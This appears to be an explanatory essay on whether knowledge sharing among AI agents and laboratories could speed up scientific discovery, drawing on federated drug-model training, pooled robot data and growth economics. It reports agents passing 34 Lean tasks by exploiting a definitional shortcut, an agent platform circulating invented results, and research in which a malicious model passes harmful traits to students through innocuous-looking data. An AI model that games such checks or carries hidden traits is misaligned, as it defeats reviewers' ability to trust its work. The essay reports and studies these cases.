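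They tested the result on 1,056 private structures they had held back. A pose counts as correct if the model puts the drug molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position. The interface measure checks the distances between atoms where the drug and the protein meet.

| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After joint training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality interfaces | 35.6% | 52.1% | 1.46 |
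| Correct poses | 28.9% | 46.8% | 1.62 |

Apheris reports that the joint model leads the strongest public model by 10 or 11 percentage points, a ratio of about 1.3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of sharing, because a company could also have improved OpenFold3 by training it on only its own few thousand structures. The joint model beat those single-company versions too, so G, counted in high-quality interfaces, is above 1. If training on one company's structures helped at all, G is below the 1.46 in the table.

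MELLODDY's smaller figures can't be compared directly with these, because its starting point already included each company's private data. The protein project may also have gained more from sharing, since a few thousand structures leave more to learn than hundreds of millions of measurements. The work had not passed peer review by September 2026, and outsiders can't freely test the model, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

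Training took less than ten weeks, but it needed a lot of preparation. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the companies agreed on common data formats, quality thresholds and a way of choosing test structures that would keep near-copies of them out of the training data. Each company's security staff had to approve the software. The training used 80 Nvidia H100 processors for almost a month (up to about 58,000 processor-hours), less than 0.2% of the processor time Meta used for Llama 3. All five companies had to finish each round before the next could begin, so a company that took 24 seconds longer than the others in each round would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

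The companies could average their weights only because they had all started from OpenFold3, so an open release made the private collaboration possible.

Only the participating companies own and receive the collaboration's model weights, and according to an excerpt from *Nature* reposted by Human Progress, the group had no plans to offer its model to anyone else. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes a public alternative that released a free model and 717 new structures, less than 4% of the number the five companies contributed privately.

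Members-only sharing changes the incentives that Arrow described. A company contributes its own data instead of money, and it doesn't have to show the data to anyone. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a similar exchange in Lilly's TuneLab, where other companies may use some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train the models on their data.

The next project could share negative results, which scientists rarely publish. In September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson began training a model to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* says their data will include a large number of molecules that tests have shown not to bind. If the project works, each company will learn from the others' failures without finding out what they tried. Apheris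 expects the final models in early 2027.

In all these projects, the partners pool only the kinds of measurements they chose in advance. They don't share unexpected discoveries, and a company that made one would still have good reason to keep it secret.

### Pooled robot data

Robotics laboratories have pooled their data. In 2023, a collaboration of 21 institutions published *Open X-Embodiment*, which put 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot into a common format. The combined dataset contained more than a million recordings of robots doing things such as opening drawers and moving objects.

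The collaboration then tested whether a robot could learn from recordings of other robots. For laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had been using. For laboratories with plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on their own recordings. It was apparently too small to learn from all the pooled recordings, because a much larger model did benefit from them.

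The large model, with 55 billion weights, gave the clearest evidence that skills had moved between robots. The researchers tested it on tasks that Google's robot had not learned from its own data but that appeared in recordings of another robot. It succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a version without the pooled data. When the researchers removed the other robot's dataset, success fell to 42.8%. Removing the dataset is a good test because the model stayed the same size and only the shared data changed.

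Because the data were public, other groups could improve on the result. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) used about 970,000 of the recordings to train a model with 7 billion weights. It beat the 55-billion-weight model by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. Part of that gain came from better data cleaning and a different base model rather than from more sharing. But a smaller team could try those improvements only because it didn't have to collect the recordings itself.

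Later work also found that more data isn't always better. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) adjusted how much each dataset counted in training. The resulting mixture outperformed equal weighting by 38% on average and expert-chosen weights by 32%. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found one reason why adding data may not help. Each laboratory's recordings tend to look alike and differ from those of other laboratories, so a model can learn to recognise the laboratory from the camera angle and guess the task from that. The model then fails when somebody moves the camera.

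### Five laboratories and one planner

Laboratories can also share a search while it is still going on. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) did this with organic molecules for lasers. Few laboratories have all the equipment and expertise needed to make and test such molecules, so the team connected five laboratories on three continents through a cloud-based AI planner. The preprint, *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), calls the process asynchronous because the laboratories didn't have to work at the same time.

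The planner used Bayesian optimisation. It fitted a statistical model to all the results so far and predicted how well each untested molecule would perform and how uncertain that prediction was. It favoured molecules that were predicted to perform well or whose testing would reduce the uncertainty. Robots made and measured the chosen molecules, the results went back to the planner, and the cycle repeated. Each laboratory's results therefore influenced what the others did next, without anyone having to read a report.

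The search found at least 21 top-performing candidates in two months. Wiseman (2024), writing for the consortium that led the work, contrasts this with 10 to 20 in the previous few decades. That comparison can't isolate the value of sharing, because the campaign also had robots, an AI planner and a concentrated effort that earlier chemists lacked. A matched comparison would give each laboratory its own planner and hide the other laboratories' results from it. This would be impossible for some steps, because a laboratory in Vancouver made larger amounts of the best materials and one in Japan built the final devices, and neither could have completed the project alone.

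The participants were mostly academics working towards a joint paper, which fits Dasgupta and David's account. Five competing companies with the same equipment would first have had to agree on who owned the 21 molecules.

### Errors and hidden traits

Methods that spread knowledge through a group can also spread mistakes. On AgentRxiv, agents could read a paper with invented results before anyone had checked it. Averaging weights reduces the effect of a mistake made by one partner. If one of five companies has mislabelled some of its structures, the joint model receives only about a fifth of the resulting change. But averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a mistake that all five make. The companies in the OpenFold3 project deliberately adopted the same rules for preparing data, so an error in those rules could affect them all. They also all received the same model, so if it underrates some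 class of molecules, all five may ignore a drug that one of them would otherwise have tested.

Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant to share. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those sequences, which never mentioned owls. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

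The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher model that gave malicious answers because of its earlier training, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the student has weights w₀ and the teacher has w₀ + u, where u is the small change that gave it the trait. For some input, let the matrix J record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·u. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

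Δ = η·Jᵀ·J·u

where η is the learning rate. The movement in the teacher's direction is

u·Δ = η·|J·u|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. The argument covers one small step, and moving towards the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that a particular trait appears. It also assumes that both models started from the same weights. In the experiments, the trait usually failed to pass between different base models.

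Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The study focused on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customers' training works, so it doesn't explain why the effect was reliable in OpenAI's models.

If the effect does extend beyond LoRA, it matters most for models with the same base, where sharing otherwise works best. Averaging requires a common base, and many companies build on the same few open models. Suppose one company's agents publish a large set of simulated measurements, and another company uses it to train a model with the same base. A reviewer could confirm that every number was correct and still miss the trait that the data passes on.

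### What safeguards cost

Partners can protect themselves in several ways, but most safeguards make the sharing slower or less complete. One way to protect secrets is to include more partners. If there are only two, either can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's exactly, but if there are five, each can recover only the sum of the other four. Encryption can also hide individual updates from the organiser, and adding random noise makes it harder to reconstruct anyone's data from the model. However, the noise also hides rare patterns, which may be what a partner most wanted to learn.

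Other safeguards protect against bad contributions. The organiser can limit the size of each update, or replace the average with the median so that one extreme value has little effect. Suppose five companies propose changes of +2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 to a model weight. The average is +0.4, but the median is 0. The median discards the +2 whether it came from faulty data or from a discovery that only one company had made.

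Examining the update and the data behind it could reveal problems, but that conflicts with the secrecy that persuaded the companies to take part. As a compromise, each partner can test the merged model on its own private examples before using it, and keep the previous version in case of trouble. Apheris describes this kind of local testing in the OpenFold3 project. The tests can catch a loss of accuracy but may miss a trait they weren't designed to find.

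Partners can withdraw a result that proves wrong from a shared record more easily than from a model that has learned from it, because they may have to retrain the model from an earlier version. A cautious group might therefore publish data immediately but merge weights only after a month of tests. Its members would receive fewer mistakes, but they would wait up to a month longer for anything they could learn only from the merged weights.

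## How much faster discovery could go

A month's wait for merged weights matters a great deal if an experiment takes an hour, and hardly at all if it takes a year. The value of faster sharing therefore depends on the rest of the research process. Economists describe that process with the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, R is research effort, and θ measures how productive that effort is. The economist Charles Jones introduced this version in 1995. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the ages of inventors.)

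The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes discovery only 1.4 times as fast, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made, leaving only hard ones.

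Better sharing could increase R by freeing time that researchers now spend on communication, raise λ by preventing duplication, and raise θ by giving each researcher more ideas to work with.

### More ideas to combine

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. Suppose 100 specialists each know 1,000 ideas that none of the others know. Each can form about 500,000 pairs of ideas, so together they can form about 50 million. A system that knew all 100,000 ideas could form about 5 billion, or 100 times as many.

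Discoveries wouldn't rise 100-fold, because most pairs of ideas are useless. Weitzman concluded that there will always be plenty of possible combinations, so growth may be limited by how many can be turned into usable ideas.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, treat choosing a hypothesis as predicting which combination will work. If one of 1,000 candidate materials works, a laboratory that tests them in random order needs about 500 tests on average. If shared data let the laboratory predict that the material is among a particular 50, it needs about 25 tests, though each test takes as long as before. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better predictions may bring little benefit unless laboratories invest in testing too.

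### Free communication

Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time communicating, and that drops to zero. Their research time rises from 70% to 100% of the total, about 1.4 times as much (1/0.7). If λ is 1, discoveries also come about 1.4 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they come only about 1.2 times as fast, because some of the extra time goes into duplicated work.

The 30% is only an illustration, because the studies of wars, computer networks and shared materials measured changes in output, not the hours that researchers saved. The exact share makes only a modest difference unless it is very high. If communication takes a share c of research time, eliminating that time multiplies the time left for other research work by 1/(1 − c), which is 1.1 for a share of 10% and 2 for a share of 50%. A tenfold gain would require researchers to spend 90% of their time on communication now. Some of that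 time is also useful, since people get ideas from reading and arguing.

### Less duplication

Larger gains could come from raising λ. If λ is 0.5, then 10,000 workers discover things only 10,000^0.5, or 100, times as fast as one worker. If better sharing raised λ to 0.75, the same workers would discover things 1,000 times as fast as one worker, or ten times as fast as before.

| Workers | Effective effort if λ = 0.5 | Effective effort if λ = 0.75 | Gain |
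|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32 |

These values of λ are also illustrative, and none of the agent experiments described so far has measured how λ changes with sharing. The gain grows with the size of the group, so a small benefit among ten agents could be consistent with a large one among a million. A small experiment could also overstate the benefit for larger groups, because λ may change with group size.

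Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up discovery indefinitely. He gives the example of a factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. His model therefore includes a ceiling on how much research effort a group can use at once. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 researchers. A group of 10,000 then makes discoveries no faster than a group of 1,000. If sharing knowledge raises the ceiling to 5,000, the group of 10,000 becomes up to five times as effective, but a group of 500 gains nothing from the higher ceiling.

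Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise this ceiling, perhaps in one large jump. New copies start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. This directly supports the claim that AI systems would collaborate better than people. But he adds that even a large jump would be finite, and that raising the ceiling further is a research problem of its own.

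Sharing also can't remove every loss that λ covers. It can stop two agents from running the same experiment, but an agent still can't start the second step before the first has finished. Sharing doesn't always prevent duplication either, since the agents on Agora posted identical scores within an hour of each other. Trammell calls the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

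He says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. One way to find out would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Why past growth can't settle the question

Historical data give some evidence about λ and φ together. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

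Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θ·R^λ·A^(φ−1). Let A stand for the number of transistors on a chip. Over 40 years it doubled about 20 times, which is a millionfold increase, while R rose 18-fold. If θ and the growth rate stayed constant, then

18^λ × 1,000,000^(φ−1) = 1

This holds whether λ is 1 and φ is 0.79 or λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.90, because the data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), at about 4.8. They can't show how much of the loss came from duplicated work, which sharing might prevent, and how much came from harder problems, which sharing can't make easier.

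The same ratio is much lower for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year, which means algorithms become three times as efficient. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.

As long as φ is below 1, a single improvement in sharing doesn't speed up growth for ever. Discoveries come faster at first, but the easier ones run out sooner, and growth returns to its old rate. Science then stays ahead of where it would have been. If sharing multiplies the rate of discovery by m, and research effort grows at a rate n each year, the eventual lead in years is

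ln(m)/(λ·n)

With m = 1.4, λ = 0.5 and effort growing at 4% a year, the lead is about 17 years. With m = 10, it is about 115 years. Raising λ has a larger effect, because long-run growth is proportional to λ. An increase from 0.5 to 0.75 would make knowledge grow 50% faster for as long as research effort kept growing at the same rate.

### Steps that sharing doesn't speed up

These examples assume that research can use all the extra effort. In practice, some steps don't get faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to this problem. If a share f of a project's time becomes S times as fast, the whole project becomes

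1/(1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90, for example, makes the whole project only about 1.65 times as fast.

| Share of project time that sharing speeds up | Those steps 1.4 times as fast | Those steps 10 times as fast | Those steps instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 9.2 | 100 |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the process, even if it makes those steps instant. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares such predictions to the productivity paradox, in which companies bought computers for years before economists could see much effect on output.

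Amdahl's law works best for a single project whose steps follow one another. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow can start another project, so waiting delays each result without necessarily reducing the number of results. That number depends more on equipment and money.

### Substitutes and complements

Amdahl's law also treats the amount of slow work as fixed, but better reasoning might reduce it. An agent that has read reports of a hundred failed syntheses may need to run five experiments instead of fifty.

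Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other. A common equation covers both cases:

F = [½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Let E be the number of experiments, L the amount of mental work, and F the resulting research effort, all starting at 1. The table shows how F changes as L increases and E stays at 1.

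| Relation between the inputs | ρ | 10 times the mental work | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 5.5 | 500.5 | No limit |
| Borderline | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Weak complements | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger complements | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Still stronger | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

(At ρ = 0 the equation becomes the square root of E times L.) The four lower rows differ little for the first tenfold increase in mental work, with gains between 1.8 and 3.2, but they differ enormously for very large increases. Results from today's modest groups of agents therefore can't show which row applies.

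Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where ρ = −0.2 for AI research and computation is the scarce input. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30, which would still compress about 30 years of work into one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well computation could substitute for researchers at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computation teams receive or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with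 twice the staff or twice the computers.

Some knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody acts in the world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems can't become good at most tasks from inside a data centre, because there is no record of people doing those tasks. For example, no dataset can contain a customer's reaction to a new product before it goes on sale. Coding is an exception because the code programmers write is itself a record of their work. Reed's argument is about how AI acquires skills, but it also applies to research, because AI systems can't share measurements that nobody has made.

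### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study bottlenecks across the whole economy, including research, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat tasks as complements, so output depends heavily on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

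In one economic model, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates because automation produces ideas that allow more automation. If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

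The numbers are rough. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, a measurement they call heroic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay written a few weeks before the March draft that gives these dates, quotes the paper as putting the first signs of an explosion sometime after 2100. The essay attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links.

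Choosing the question might be a weak link in research. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, remarks that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the gain in any field as depending on the fraction of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Better knowledge sharing would mostly affect productivity. It would affect the fraction of tasks only if AI systems could learn from one another to do work that none of them could do before.

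### When AI research improves AI

Sharing could have a larger effect in AI research than elsewhere, because better AI systems can speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1

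They use a return to research of about 1, the ratio they estimated from past growth. For the gain from better algorithms, they use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, rise with computation. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per index point, compounded. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold gain over a 16-point rise. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive, and the index has risen by 16 points since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and AI tools had no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

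The result would reverse under another estimate they cite, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the measured 9%. Research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

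With the threshold at 15%, research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points, instead of fourfold. For better sharing to make up the difference, it would have had to multiply effort by another 2 or 3 during the same period. The benefit of sharing would have to grow as the models improved, because an advantage that copies had all along would speed up every generation of models equally.

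Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Even a clear acceleration in AI research might not carry over to other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is likely to speed up first in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

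### More papers and slower progress

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that producing more research could slow scientific progress. The number of papers has grown enormously while several measures suggest that progress has been flat or slowing, a gap they call the production-progress paradox. They blame it mainly on a system that predates AI and rewards scientists for quantity. They liken the use of AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

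They also expect AI to add errors. They found more than 600 papers in their review that made mistakes in using machine learning. Another danger is that accurate predictions can keep a wrong theory in use, much as astronomers once improved an Earth-centred model of the planets by adding more circles.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about incentives that research agents need not share. An agent doesn't need a long list of publications to get a job, though its owner may want the publications. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of a slowdown is also open to dispute, and they treat at least one of the studies they cite as preliminary. Their argument is strongest where scientists don't have time to read every paper, because reading weak papers leaves less time for better ones.

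By September 2026, some researchers had run into this limit with AI agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents had produced months' worth of material to review, say that the bottleneck has moved from producing results to reviewing them. They also cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, says that human checking of AI-generated papers is also making publishing slower and more expensive.

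Much of the work of reviewing AI-generated solutions can be wasted, as an example in Gusev and Bernal Neira's survey of earlier work shows. An AI system screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. People graded 200 of these and found that 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, though most of the 13 turned out to be rediscoveries. Reviewers read about 15 solutions for each meaningful one.

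If reviewers can grade 200 solutions a month, and the quality stays the same, they will find about 13 meaningful ones whether the agents produce 200 or 20,000. Once agents produce more than reviewers can grade, sharing knowledge adds nothing if it only increases production, but it could still help by raising quality. Agents with a good shared record of known results could have discarded many of the rediscoveries before a person saw them.

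### Machines that check results

Machines can do some of the reviewing. With a proof in Lean, people only have to check the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

That remaining check is necessary. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a group of agents that completed 71 tasks in Lean, 34 of them by exploiting a shortcut in a definition. In another case, a human reviewer found that a theorem about the physics of gases, which Lean had accepted, was true only because one of its definitions covered nothing except zero.

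Outside mathematics, AI reviewers can rerun a paper's calculations and compare the results with those it reports. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantial concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. AI reviewers could miss many errors and still match human reviewers, who in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts.

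Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they miss many of the same errors. In one test, the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding a serious error, nine independent reviewers would all miss it only 4% of the time, but two would both miss it 49% of the time. Reviewers that share everything with the agents they check are likely to do even worse, so a laboratory might keep its reviewers out of the sharing.

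### Automated laboratories

Robots may also reduce the shortage of experiments. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes hybrid systems in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Such laboratories can work through the night and record details that a person would forget to write down. They also suit direct sharing, because one laboratory's result can immediately change another's next experiment, as in the search for laser molecules.

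People still have to build each of these laboratories for a particular kind of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira say the laboratories depend on a stated goal, purpose-built equipment and a narrow range of possible experiments. A laboratory designed to mix chemicals can't run experiments on mice, even if its planning software identifies a promising one. A robot scientist called Adam made discoveries about yeast genes in the 2000s, but engineers had supplied its model of the organism, its tests and its hardware.

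Automation also increases the number of experiments more easily than it shortens each one, since cells grow no faster for a robot.

### Mathematics, machine learning and biology

How much sharing could speed up a field depends largely on how the field tests its ideas.

| Field | What a test needs | What sharing can save | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning and computation | Repeated attempts and rediscoveries | Checking what a formal statement means, and judging its importance |
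| Machine learning | Training runs | Repeated experiments and known bad settings | Long training runs and the supply of processors |
| Biology | Cells, animals or patients | Failed compounds and methods | Growth, follow-up and safety approval |

Mathematics has the fewest physical limits. Agents can try thousands of approaches at once, and a lemma that one agent proves is immediately useful to the others. The recent runs on the Riemann zeros and the Navier–Stokes equations needed large-scale computation but no laboratory. If sharing could speed up 99% of the work tenfold, the work as a whole would go about nine times as fast. The remaining 1% would include deciding which results matter, and it would take up a larger share of the total time as the rest got faster.

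In machine learning, experiments run on computers but are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and most of the rest into experiments. If a quarter of all experiments repeated earlier ones and a shared record prevented this, the same computers could run a third more new experiments. This would help most where a lack of computing power limits progress, but it wouldn't shorten a training run in which each step depends on the one before.

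Research in machine learning is also easier to automate when a program can score the result. ScientistTwo, a system from Google, reportedly improved on published methods for 86 of 107 problems that came with such a score. It cost about $3,800 per problem on the 33 tasks for which Google analysed costs. A different system using one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.8, failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two open research questions. Gusev and Bernal Neira take this contrast to suggest that better software around a model can overcome its limits. But the tasks differed too, and automatic scores may explain part of the contrast. Such scores can also mislead. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders had accepted on a well-known coding test.

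Biology has the longest waits. Finding out whether a cancer drug helps patients survive for five years takes five years, however well the researchers communicate. Trials on people also need ethical approval and enough volunteers. Sharing knowledge can still make each trial more useful. Suppose companies test 100 drugs in six-year trials and 10 work. If pooled data helped them choose better candidates and 20 worked, patients would get twice as many new drugs but would still wait six years for the first ones.
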